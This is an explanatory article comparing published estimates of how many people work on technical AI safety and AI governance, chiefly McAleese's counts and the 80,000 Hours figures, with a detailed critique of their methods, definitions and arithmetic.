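# How many people work on technical AI safety and on AI governance: the published headcounts

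## What is being counted, and how?

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research in 2022, and about 100 on the non-technical side of the field. His second count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), found about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, suspects that such counts are too low and puts the total at "a few thousand people".

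"AI safety" in these counts means work to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The worst catastrophes, called existential, are human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of control over the future. Few people made these counts, and they worked quickly. Benjamin Hilton spent about two days on an earlier estimate for 80,000 Hours, which he explained in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). Much of the disagreement between the totals comes from what each person decided to include.

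### The terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | Research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not | An interpretability researcher, who examines the inside of a neural network to find what produces a dangerous behaviour |
| AI governance work | Research, policy design, regulation and advice on how companies and states should handle risks from AI | A policy analyst who drafts legal protections for whistleblowers at AI companies |
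| Non-technical AI safety | McAleese's wider category: governance work plus advocacy, forecasting and strategy research | A campaigner for a pause in AI development |
| FTE (full-time equivalent) | One person's full working time | A lecturer who gives half her week to safety research, and so counts as 0.5 |
| Direct work | Work on the risk itself | An engineer who builds tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models |
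| Complementary roles | 80,000 Hours' name for the support jobs that it leaves out of its count of direct work | An operations manager at a safety research institute |

The 2025 figure of 500 covers the wider non-technical category. About a fifth of the staff on that list work at organisations that McAleese labels advocacy or forecasting, so by his labels 500 is too high for AI governance alone.

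Hilton defined direct work narrowly. He excluded people still training for a safety career, as well as machine learning engineers whose systems might turn out useful for safety research but had some other main purpose. He also excluded "indirect" work, such as AI ethics research on other harms that may also reduce existential risk. This left around 400 people. He thought roughly another 800 worked in complementary roles, such as office management, though he was highly uncertain about this. The total is therefore around 400 or 1,200, depending on whether those roles are counted.

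One reader who replied to Hilton disliked the phrase "directly working". The reader argued that many researchers do work that is technically indistinguishable from that of the people counted, and that there is little agreement on which work reduces existential risk most. Using the label then amounts to telling potential allies that they don't count. This seems right for a topic like robustness, where a paper on making a model resist manipulated inputs looks much the same whatever its author worries about. But anyone who drops the restriction needs another one, or much ordinary machine learning research will qualify.

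The counts also cover different ranges of risks. McAleese told a commenter that his technical list covers misuse of AI by people as well as misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The "few thousand" figure is broader still. 80,000 Hours repeats it in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* but adds that not all of these people work on the danger of AI systems seeking power for themselves. This difference in subject matter may explain some of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand.

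### A job that fits both sides

80,000 Hours classifies testing AI models for dangerous abilities as technical safety, and standards and auditing as governance. Someone who writes code and runs these tests for a regulator, then reports the results to officials who must decide what to do, is plainly doing both. In the same article, 80,000 Hours calls for more people who combine the two, including government staff who can design technical policy solutions.

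McAleese dealt with the problem by splitting some organisations between his two 2025 lists. He counted 50 FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, as technical and 25 as governance. He put all 25 FTEs he counted at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, on the non-technical list. A member of its staff replied that a large part of the centre's relevant work is technical evaluation and benchmarking, which its researchers then use to advise on policy.

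The definitions allow either treatment, but the choice affects the result. If the Institute's 50 technical staff are counted under governance, on the grounds that they work for a government and inform its policy, the rounded totals change from 600 for technical safety and 500 for governance to 550 each.

### Listing organisations and their staff

The most common method, which McAleese used for both of his counts, is to list every organisation known to work on AI safety, estimate the relevant FTEs at each and add them up. For the 2025 count, he found organisations with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites himself to estimate the staff. The total is easy to split into technical and non-technical FTEs because the counter has already classified each organisation, or part of one, as technical or non-technical.

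Strictly speaking, that total is the number of people at AI safety organisations. An academic who works on technical safety raised this objection with McAleese, adding that plenty of people do safety research full-time at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. The critic suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at American university initiatives with "responsible AI" in their titles. McAleese agreed that he was using the number of people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the number who do safety research. He gave the example of a researcher who thinks of herself as a language model specialist and divides her time between ordinary benchmarking and new alignment methods. In principle she should count as a fraction of an FTE, but his list omits her.

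Broad institutes can inflate the total, because only some of their staff work on AI safety and the counter may guess too high a fraction. The Leverhulme Centre respondent thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs, or about six, worked on the governance of very advanced AI, and expected similar inflation at other broad institutes. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in some cases. The academic critic expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. That is probably correct for the field as a whole, but less clear for the non-technical list, where broad institutes are common.

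### Using a database of people

A headcount can also start from named individuals. AI Watch, a website Issa Rice began building in 2017, lists people, their positions and the organisations where they held them. If its dates and job descriptions were complete, anyone could use it to count how many people worked on technical safety and on governance in any year.

AI Watch's records are far from complete. The June 2024 version listed 9,061 positions, of which 6,172 had no end date, so it is unclear which of those people had left. Nearly all the positions (8,928) had no subject, which makes the database almost no use for separating technical researchers from policy staff. It lists 931 positions starting in 2021 and 32 starting in 2024. Even though the 2024 figure covers only half a year, the drop must reflect a lag in data entry much more than a collapse in hiring.

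Rice's rules for inclusion are also loose, as he says. He includes office managers, and may include someone for writing a couple of blog posts. At companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), he includes only the safety staff if he can identify them, and everyone if he can't. His entry for OpenAI has 363 names, whereas McAleese's lists for 2025 include 25 safety FTEs there, 15 of them technical.

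All of this inflates a careless count, and so do people with several affiliations. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, appears under ten organisations. But the database also omits people, mainly individual researchers, former staff and interns, whom most organisations leave off their team pages. Hilton, who used AI Watch for one of his estimates, expected errors in both directions. Users have to rely on their own judgement to correct for departures, duplicates and irrelevant jobs, so the result depends quite a lot on who does the counting.

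### Counting authors

Counting published authors can find people whom organisation lists overlook. The counter collects papers or forum posts on AI safety over some period and counts each author once. This includes more people than work on the subject full-time, because a doctoral student with one paper counts as much as someone who has done nothing else for five years. But it omits people whose work never appears under their own names, which would include many civil servants, campaigners and company employees. An author count will therefore probably be too high for academic research and too low for policy.

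One variant multiplies the estimated number of researchers in a discipline by the estimated fraction of their work that bears on AI safety. This gives FTEs directly, but the result is extremely sensitive to the fraction. In a hypothetical discipline of 100,000 researchers, raising the relevant share from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent adds 200 FTEs, and it would take a great deal of reading to know which share was right. Hilton included an academic share in one of his three estimates, which came to 580 technical FTEs, compared with 196 from AI Watch and 267 from an adapted version of McAleese's 2022 list.

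### Counting people who label themselves

Researchers can tag their Google Scholar profiles with their fields of interest. McAleese found 45 profiles with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025. He took the rise as evidence that the field had grown.

Tagged scholarly profiles are easy to count, and the count does not depend on anyone's list of organisations. But adding the tag takes almost no effort, and a law professor may list it alongside four others while spending a few weeks a year on the subject. The tag also doesn't separate work on catastrophic risks from work on, say, data protection. The number of tagged profiles would therefore tend to overstate FTEs among academics, and it leaves out governance staff who have no scholarly profile. The trend over time may also mislead, because someone who had worked on technology regulation for a decade could have adopted the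 tag in 2023 because the phrase had become popular, and would then look like a newcomer.

### What people want the number for

People mostly want a headcount to argue that the field is neglected. If few people work on a problem, the most useful tasks are more likely to be still undone, and one more person makes a larger difference. 80,000 Hours compares its count of a few thousand people with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental organisation, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison is loose because those figures cover all employees, including accountants, whereas the best-known AI safety figures try to exclude support staff. Still, the Nature Conservancy is only one of many organisations in its field, and even a large correction would leave AI safety small beside environmental protection or public health.

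A rough number is good enough for this purpose. Hilton had earlier published an estimate of 300 people, and he remarked that revising it to 400 hardly affected any decision, because the field was highly neglected either way. He gave this as one reason for not spending longer on the estimate.

Rough numbers also get repeated. "Only 400 people" became familiar enough that someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*. McAleese replied that the field had grown since his estimate, and that he suspected academic work had grown faster than the movement's own new organisations. In March 2026, Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* used a headcount to criticise the AI companies. Olson wrote that the people working to make the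 technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and contrasted this with the money going into more powerful systems. Her rough estimate was about company staffing, so it isn't comparable with totals that include universities, charities and governments.

80,000 Hours encourages readers to consider technical research, governance or a mixture of the two. A reader who accepts the argument about neglect may well apply it again within the field and join the smaller side. That choice depends on the ratio of technical to governance workers, which was three to one in McAleese's figures for 2022 and six to five in those for 2025. If the two counts measure the same thing, someone who chose governance in 2022 because it had a third as many people would find most of that reason gone by 2025. The 2025 ratio is so close to even that classifying a few dozen evaluators or campaigners differently could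 change which side is smaller. The ratio also leaves out how many people each side could usefully employ, and there is no reason to think that the right proportion is one to one.

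## How many AI safety researchers were counted in 2022?

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022), a forum post, listed organisations with a total of 277 full-time technical researchers and 86 non-technical ones. McAleese rounded these to 300 and 100, and the total of 363 to 400. The three-to-one ratio of technical to non-technical researchers for 2022 comes from this post alone. He used "researcher" to mean anyone working on AI safety, including engineers and analysts.

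### Earlier estimates

Before this, the usual answer was about 100. McAleese called that the generally accepted order of magnitude, and most of the estimates he collected fit it. An article in Vox put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 50 in 2020, and a presentation put it below 100 in 2021. In 2022 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reckoned on Twitter that there were about ten groups of ten researchers, up from about 30 people in 2017. A post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the alignment field publishes, gave 150 the same year. tlevin (2022), in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, gave 100 to 200. ("EAs" are members of the effective altruism movement.)

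Two figures on his list were higher, but both covered more than technical research. 80,000 Hours estimated 300 people for 2022, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,500. Its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put about two-thirds of them, or about 200, in technical research. The other figure was 450 people working on AI safety in 2021, out of roughly 2,000 "highly engaged" members of the effective altruism movement. tlevin cites a similar number, 430, from a survey of the movement and notes that it includes people working on governance.

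In a footnote, tlevin explains that the range of 100 to 200 draws on the survey and two older estimates, "fewer than 100" for 2017 and "around 50" for 2018. One reader called the range a serious undercount, having found 300 people two years earlier. tlevin replied that the reader's count included 40 people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, although MIRI's research page named nine. The reader then guessed that 600 people were working seriously on at least one alignment project, which might amount to 350 full-time equivalents.

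Todd also abandoned his estimate of 100. He commented under McAleese's post that the Twitter figure had been off the top of his head and did not include the last year of growth. His latest estimate was 300 technical researchers, though he thought this more likely to be too high than too low. The change from 100 to 300 therefore seems to be largely a correction rather than a tripling of the field within a year.

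### The technical list

McAleese estimated the size of each organisation from four kinds of evidence, which he trusted in this order, from most to least: web pages that name the researchers, information from people who worked there, counts of authors, and LinkedIn's staff figures.

For DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, he ran a script to collect the publications with a safety tag and counted the distinct authors. For OpenAI, he identified the safety publications by hand and counted their authors. He also scraped the Alignment Forum, where researchers post work on alignment, to find active people who belonged to no organisation. The table he used for his growth model lists 50 researchers for the forum.

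Thomas Kwa objected that most of the forum's authors weren't independent. He named eight prominent ones from that year and thought four or five of them already worked at organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so, kept those who didn't work at any of the listed organisations, and merged them with a miscellaneous row. The merged row, "Other", came to 80 and is by far the largest in his final table.

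| Technical organisation | Estimate | 95% range | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other (independent researchers, students, trainees) | 80 | 15–150 | Medium |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (Berkeley) | 25 | 5–50 | Medium |
| DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | Medium |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | Medium |
| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | Low |
| Redwood Research | 12 | 10–20 | High |
| Six organisations at 10 each | 60 | 30–114 | Mostly high |
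| Ten smaller groups | 45 | 24–74 | Mixed |
| Total | 277 | 99–558 | Medium |

More than a quarter of the technical researchers are thus in a row with no named organisation. That row includes master's and doctoral students and people on training programmes, some of whom Hilton's narrower definition would exclude. Writing a forum post is also weak evidence of full-time work. McAleese estimated, by fitting a curve to the forum's data, that about 80 people had posted once in six months, 16 twice and 6 three times.

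The count for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI also depends heavily on students. A reader on LessWrong could find only about six people there doing recognisable alignment research. McAleese rechecked the center's website and found 40 names, including 21 graduate students and 11 interns. He treated these as full-time researchers, but doubted that all 40 worked there full-time and lowered his estimate from 30 to 25. The same reader put the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, at perhaps four people. McAleese found 12, nine of them research scholars, doctoral students or affiliates, and kept his figure of 10. An overview from the same year, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, gives a figure of about three people for the institute's group on the incentives of AI agents and a guess of 20 for the whole institute.

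McAleese's figure of 20 for OpenAI also looks high. In March 2023 *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the company's scalable alignment team, which worked on supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, at about seven people. McAleese later told a commenter that the team had probably had 5 to 10 members. His figure may still be defensible, since counting everyone who wrote safety papers would include people on other teams, but some of them presumably spent much of their time on other work. With seven at OpenAI, six at Berkeley and four at Oxford, the technical total would be 239. The same post called 300 plausible "if we're counting generously", which seems about right for the organisations McAleese listed.

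McAleese deleted his entries for Google Brain and Meta because he knew too little about them. He also warned that he had probably missed other groups, so the true figure could be higher.

His range of 99 to 558 technical researchers is probably too wide. He gave each row a range that he thought had a 95% chance of containing the true number, and the totals are the sums of the lower and upper ends. The true total could be as low as 99 only if he had guessed far too high in almost every row. If the errors in the rows were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would be roughly 200 to 375. They aren't fully independent, because a stricter rule about students would lower several rows together, so the right range is probably wider than that but narrower than his.

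### The non-technical list

McAleese thought his non-technical figure was less accurate than his technical one because the category was harder to define and he had researched it less. He first counted 93 people. Commenters, mainly one who posts as Mauricio, then went through the count row by row.

| Non-technical organisation | First figure | Final figure | Final 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 10 | 10 | 5–40 |
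| Centre for the Governance of AI | 10 | 10 | 5–15 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 10 | 1–20 |
| DeepMind | 5 | 10 | 1–20 |
| Other | none | 10 | 5–30 |
| Rethink Priorities | none | 8 | 5–10 |
| Open Philanthropy | none | 5 | 2–15 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 10 | 4 | 3–10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 4 | 2–10 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | 4 | 3–6 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 5 | 3 | 2–7 |
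| GoodAI | 10 | moved to the technical list | |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | 0 | |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | 0 | |
| Two others | 8 | 8 | 7–20 |
| Total | 93 | 86 | 41–203 |

The corrections took 40 people off the list and added 33, so the total hardly changed. Mauricio pointed out that the Stanford and Berkeley initiatives had no full-time research staff of this kind, and their 15 people were removed. GoodAI, an AI company, had published a research agenda that didn't mention policy, so McAleese moved its 10 people to the technical count. The count for the two Cambridge centres, Leverhulme and CSER, fell from 15 to 7 after Mauricio argued that they had only a few relevant researchers between them. At the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, Mauricio found about two people with research titles, while McAleese counted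 five on policy and governance and then settled on four. For Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, Mauricio had heard of about three full-time equivalents, and another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, thought there were at least five.

The additions were just as rough. Peter Wildeford wrote that Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, had eight people on AI governance and strategy, and McAleese added them directly to the count. When Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI had more than five non-technical people, McAleese doubled its row to 10. He doubled DeepMind's row as well. For "Other", he looked at the 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance", found about eight people who weren't at the listed organisations and entered 10, though Mauricio thought four was a better estimate.

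The main remaining disagreement was about CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Mauricio said that it wasn't focused on AI safety and that well under ten of its people were. McAleese saw a core group of about five researchers and another 20 to 30 around them. They had produced more than 20 publications that year, only about half of them on AI governance, and he kept his count for CSET at 10. The two differed on whether ordinary research on AI and national security belongs in the count.

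Mauricio's total was about 55. That figure would have meant five technical researchers for every non-technical one, compared with 3.2 in the final table. McAleese had low confidence in three of the estimates of 10 (OpenAI, DeepMind and "Other"), and without them the total is 56. Rounding 86 up to 100 added 14 people, more than he found at any single organisation on the list. The figure of 100 is a reasonable round number for a field of somewhere between 50 and 100 listed people, but it is too uncertain to use as a precise starting point for measuring growth.

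### The growth model

McAleese also estimated how fast the technical side was growing. He had no comparable headcounts for earlier years, so he assumed that each organisation's research staff had grown in a straight line from zero in its founding year to the 2022 number. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, was founded in 2016 and has 30 people in this table, so he estimated 5 people in 2017, 10 in 2018 and so on. He added up the estimates for each year since 2000 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals, which gave growth of about 28% a year. The number of organisations rose by about 14% a year.

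He extended the curve to 1,000 technical researchers by 2028. Elsewhere in the post, he more cautiously expected growth from 300 in 2022 to 1,000 by 2030, which would require an increase of only 16% a year. He expected growth to continue because funding had risen, more capable AI would draw people in, and the systems available for study would become more like the ones people worried about.

McAleese's two best-known numbers, 300 researchers in 2022 and 28% annual growth, together imply about 630 researchers in 2025 (300 × 1.28³). But his *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports that the old model predicted 484.

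This is because the fitted curve doesn't pass through 300. Dividing 484 by 1.28³ gives a fitted value of about 231 for 2022. Growing 231 by 28% a year for six years gives 1,016, which matches his forecast for 2028. He also describes the curve as starting from "about 200" in 2022.

| Starting point for 2022 | Researchers | After three years at 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Published round figure | 300 | 629 |
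| Sum of the main technical table | 277 | 581 |
| Sum of the table used for the growth model | 237 | 497 |
| Value on the fitted curve | 231 | 484 |

Rounding accounts for 23 of the 69 missing researchers. Another 40 are missing because the growth model uses a different table from the headcount. That table omits four groups with a total of 20 people, and it lists 50 forum authors where the main table lists 80 people under "Other". It also lists 30 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and 15 at MIRI, the figures from before the comments. McAleese apparently corrected the main table but not this one. The last six are the difference between the growth table's total and the curve, which doesn't have to pass through any particular point.

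McAleese himself got this wrong. About a year and a half after his post, he answered the question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* by applying a year and a half of growth at 28% a year to the rounded total of 400, which gave 580. His starting figure was higher than the model's, and he applied the technical growth rate to governance staff, whose growth he had not modelled.

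The 28% annual growth rate is uncertain because it depends on founding dates and an assumption about how organisations grow. Projecting back from 231 technical researchers in 2022 at that rate gives about 86 in 2018, 141 in 2020 and 180 in 2021. The estimates that tlevin and McAleese cite are lower, at about 50 for both 2018 and 2020 and fewer than 100 for 2021. The field may have grown faster than 28% a year, but more likely the earlier estimates left out many of the students and independent researchers on McAleese's 2022 list. Todd's Twitter figures of 30 people in 2017 and 100 in 2022 imply growth of 27% a year, but replacing the 100 with his revised figure of 300 raises the rate to 58%.

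## Where do the 80,000 Hours figures come from?

In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that 300 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI. It raised the estimate to 400 on 19 December 2022, and by 2026 it put the number at "a few thousand". Only the two 2022 estimates included both an uncertainty interval and the share of people doing technical work.

| Published | People | 90% interval | Technical share | Basis |
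|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | 100–1,500 | About two-thirds | AI Watch |
| 19 December 2022 | 400 | 200–1,000 | About three-quarters | Three estimates combined |
| February 2026 | A few thousand | None | None | No published method |

Benjamin Hilton produced both 2022 figures. In January 2023, he explained the second, saying he hoped it was a better estimate and that the rise did not represent a notable change in the number of researchers.

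His warning matters even more for the split than for the total. Two-thirds of 300 is 200 technical workers and 100 others, while three-quarters of 400 is 300 technical workers and 100 others. The revision therefore raised only the technical estimate, and the ratio went from two to one to three to one without anyone having to be hired. Someone who read the two figures as a time series would conclude that technical safety had grown by half within months while governance had not grown.

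### The figure of 300

The estimate of 300 people came from AI Watch and took Hilton three or four hours to produce. When Hilton announced the profile containing the estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked how so few people could be working on a problem that had been among the movement's top priorities for most of a decade.

Hilton replied that he was being strict and wouldn't count, for example, the time he had spent writing the profile or the time of anyone else at 80,000 Hours. He also thought that hardly anyone outside effective altruism worked on the problem. Of the movement's perhaps 10,000 engaged members, he guessed that one or two thousand focused on existential risk or the long-term future, and that 10 per cent of these worked full-time on AI, a share he considered pretty high. His figure of 300 would be a higher share, 15 to 30 per cent of one or two thousand.

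Assuming that the field sits inside the movement makes counting much easier, because someone who knows the movement's organisations can then find nearly everybody. This assumption was probably a fair approximation for 2015. It was more doubtful by 2022, and one of the three estimates behind the figure of 400 departs from it by adding a share of academic research.

### Whom Hilton counted

For the revised figure, Hilton counted only direct work and excluded trainees and general machine learning engineers. He included only the time people spent on potentially existential risks. He also left out people working on problems that might affect those risks indirectly, such as preventing wars between great powers or improving how institutions make decisions.

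The non-technical quarter of the 400 included advocates as well as people in governance and strategy research, so it is closer to McAleese's non-technical category than to governance work alone.

Hilton knew that other people would draw these lines differently, and he aimed for a total that would be a truthful answer across a range of plausible definitions. This is sensible for a single headline number, but it means that the figure of 400 doesn't correspond exactly to any one rule that another person could apply and check.

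### Three estimates

Hilton made three estimates of the FTEs on each side.

| Source | Technical: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy: mean (90% interval) | Total | Technical workers per governance worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 | 1.3 |
| Adapted from Gavin Leech | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 | 5.8 |
| Adapted from McAleese | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 | 3.3 |

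For the AI Watch estimate, Hilton looked at how many staff the database listed for each organisation, both in total and in 2022, and how many of them were researchers. He then judged how many FTEs at each organisation worked directly on existential risk. The database was of almost no use for the split, since even in June 2024 it had only 49 positions marked as technical research, one as policy and one as strategy. The ratio of 1.3 is therefore based on Hilton's own view of what each organisation did.

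This ratio may be too low for two reasons. When an organisation studies global catastrophic risks in general, Issa Rice tries to include only its AI staff in AI Watch, but he includes everyone if he can't tell who works on AI. Many such organisations do mainly non-technical work, so this would inflate the governance count. The database also omits many individual researchers, which would lower the technical count. McAleese's 2022 list included 80 independent researchers, students and trainees, which is close to the gap of 71 between the technical means from AI Watch and from McAleese. Hilton may have corrected for the surplus staff when he judged each organisation, but correcting for people missing from the database is much harder.

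The estimate adapted from Leech gives the highest technical figure because it includes a share of academic computer science. Hilton changed Leech's share to fit his own definition and added a related estimate for academics outside computer science. The upper end of the adapted estimate's technical interval is almost 15 times its lower end, compared with about seven times for AI Watch and five for McAleese. Most of the people this method adds are researchers nobody has listed by name.

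For the third estimate, Hilton moved a few organisations between McAleese's categories. The results, 267 and 81, are close to the 277 and 86 in McAleese's tables. The intervals are also close to McAleese's and are probably too wide for the same reason.

### Combining them

Hilton combined the three estimates with a geometric mean, which means multiplying them together and taking the cube root. For technical work this gives

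(196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3) ≈ 312,

and for governance and strategy

(151 × 100 × 81)^(1/3) ≈ 107.

The sum is 419, of which technical work makes up 74 per cent. Rounding produces the published figures of 400 people and three-quarters.

A geometric mean is a reasonable choice when estimates differ by multiples, because it stops one very high number from dominating. An ordinary average would have given 348 technical and 111 governance workers, a total of about 460. That is about 40 more people than the geometric mean gives, but the share hardly changes.

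The choice of sources makes much more difference. The table below shows what the same calculation gives if one source is left out.

| Sources used | Technical | Governance and strategy | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 312 | 107 | 419 | 74% |
| Without AI Watch | 394 | 90 | 484 | 81% |
| Without Leech | 229 | 111 | 340 | 67% |
| Without McAleese | 337 | 123 | 460 | 73% |

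Without the Leech estimate, the technical share is two-thirds, the same as 80,000 Hours published before the revision. So most of the apparent shift towards technical work comes from including an uncertain number of academics.

The published figure of three-quarters for technical work also averages sources that disagree widely. Technical work made up 56 per cent of the AI Watch numbers and 85 per cent of the Leech numbers. The combined ratio of technical to governance workers, 2.9, is close to McAleese's 3.2, but this is something of a coincidence. It shouldn't count as independent confirmation either, because McAleese's list was one of the three sources.

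### The interval

To combine the intervals, Hilton assumed that each estimate followed a roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the central estimate is 200, for example, the true number is as likely to be below 100 as above 400. The assumption suits headcounts because they can't be negative and because mistakes in estimating them are likely to be multiplicative, such as guessing that half of an institute works on AI safety when the true fraction is a quarter.

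The lognormal fit is only approximate. The mean of a lognormal distribution is always above its midpoint (the square root of the product of the interval's two ends), but in three of Hilton's six estimates the stated mean is slightly below it. For example, the Leech estimate for governance has a mean of 100 and a midpoint of 113. The discrepancies are small compared with the width of the intervals.

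Combining the three estimates narrows the range for the total only if their errors are at least partly independent. If all three were too high or too low together, the range would be roughly 150 to 1,080. If their errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the range would shrink to about 220 to 720. Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 is between these in width, closer to the first. That seems about right, since the three sources cover many of the same organisations and all depend on Hilton's judgement of what counts as direct work.

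He published no interval for the split, but the AI Watch intervals for the two sides overlap heavily. If those intervals are treated as lognormal, with independent errors, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that governance workers already outnumbered technical workers in 2022. With the numbers adapted from Leech and McAleese, the chance is about 6 or 7 per cent. These probabilities are rough, but they show that a later headcount near parity would be weak evidence about whether governance had overtaken technical work if it were compared with the AI Watch estimate instead of McAleese's.

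### Support staff

Hilton used AI Watch again to estimate the number of people in complementary roles. For each relevant organisation with enough information in the database, he calculated the ratio of researchers to all staff in 2022, then averaged those ratios. Applying the average to the whole field gave 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357. 80,000 Hours rounded the estimate to 800.

The lower end is too low, since a field with hundreds of researchers must have more than two people in support. The low figure probably arises because Hilton modelled the ratio as a normal distribution, which, with a wide enough spread, allows values close to one, where almost all staff are researchers. The central figure implies about 1.8 support workers for every person doing direct work, which seems high for small research groups. Rice lists everyone at some AI companies, so the data may count ordinary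 product staff as support for safety research.

The estimate also covers less than the phrase "complementary roles" suggests. In the profile, Hilton gave journalism and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) as examples of these roles. The estimate uses a ratio taken from the staff of AI safety organisations, so it can't account for journalists or donors who work elsewhere.

### Krueger's objection

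The reader who objected to the phrase "directly working" was David Krueger, an academic whose safety research group at Cambridge is listed with 15 FTEs in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Besides questioning the boundary between safety research and ordinary machine learning, he thought that stressing neglectedness was likely to be counterproductive in the climate of early 2023, especially if done carelessly. He thought it encouraged an "us-vs-them" attitude when AI researchers were already becoming more concerned about powerful AI on their own. He also suspected that what agreement there was about the most useful work came partly from the community's insularity.

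Instead, he wanted people to clarify which kinds of research are especially useful for existential safety, seek agreement on this outside the community, and encourage more researchers to focus on it explicitly.

Much of this concerns how to talk to potential allies, and even an accurate headcount could put them off. But if Krueger was right that concern was spreading through the wider discipline, most newcomers would have no connection to the organisations in AI Watch or on McAleese's list, and counts based on those sources would miss a larger share of the field each year. His proposal might help, because an agreed account of which research counts would let someone classify papers by their content, regardless of who wrote them or why.

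### Two days' work

Hilton spent only about two days on the revised estimate because he didn't expect more time to improve it much. The underlying data had large errors that he saw no easy way to reduce, and a longer study would still have needed the same subjective judgements about who counts. He expected to have made several mistakes, both in judging individual organisations and in the arithmetic, and hoped they would roughly cancel out.

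This is a good argument for showing that the field is neglected, but a poor one for working out which side is larger. If Hilton wrongly put a policy researcher on the technical list, the total would still be correct, but the technical and governance counts would both be wrong. More work, such as checking what staff at the 20 largest organisations did, could plausibly have reduced such errors.

One reader asked Hilton how many people should be working on the problem, since readers couldn't tell from the profile whether 400 should become 500 or 500,000. Another replied that a few thousand FTEs seemed the minimum, based on the resources needed to solve similar problems in the past. 80,000 Hours now believes the field has a few thousand people, yet it still describes AI risks as severely neglected. Either it thinks more people are needed than the second reader did, or it counts many people who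 work on the problem only part-time.

### "A few thousand"

The current figure appears in Zershaaneh Qureshi's *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems* (2026), which cites McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 and then gives a higher number. 80,000 Hours justifies the higher number by saying that the 1,100 might be an undercount, because it covers only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. This slightly overstates the restriction, since McAleese's lists also include parts of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several university research groups and the European AI Office. But the total may still be an undercount, as McAleese himself accepted.

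The 80,000 Hours profile on power-seeking AI gives the same reason and the same estimate, but starts from the organisation's figure of 300 for 2022. The estimate of 1,100 is 3.7 times that figure and 2.75 times the revised figure of 400. The profile's sentence is accurate, because 80,000 Hours did publish 300 in 2022, but the organisation replaced that figure with a better one later that year. Part of the larger increase therefore comes from Hilton's correction.

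80,000 Hours also publishes a lower number. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, its guide to careers in recruiting and training people for the field, puts the number of people working full-time on the risks at "a few dozen" in 2017 and "over a thousand" in 2025. It gives the growth as 3,000 per cent, which would turn 35 people into 1,085. This is much closer to McAleese's total than to "a few thousand". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the guide refers to full-time work and 3,000 is over a thousand, but they give very different impressions of the field's size.

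The same guide contains some evidence for the higher figure. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would have to be former BlueDot students, which is hard to believe given how many researchers were already working before BlueDot existed. Some of the 1,000 are presumably in operations, training or other jobs that Hilton would have classed as complementary. Even so, 1,100 is probably well below the number of people who would say they work on AI safety.

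Support staff alone might account for much of the gap. Hilton's figures imply 1.8 support staff for each person doing direct work. Applied to 1,100 people, that ratio would add about 2,000, for a total of about 3,100. The ratio is doubtful, and there is no indication that 80,000 Hours reached "a few thousand" this way. But someone could arrive at the current figure by adding support staff, without finding any researchers McAleese had missed.

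Benjamin Todd holds a similar view. A reader of his newsletter asked whether anyone had counted the people working on different AI risks, and recalled an 80,000 Hours figure of 200 from around 2021. Todd replied that, from knowing the organisations in the field, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people worked on misalignment, but not tens of thousands. He thought many of the other risks received less attention. His estimate is an informed guess at the order of magnitude, so it could mean 2,000 people or 8,000. It is still higher than McAleese's count, which covers misuse and governance as well as misalignment.

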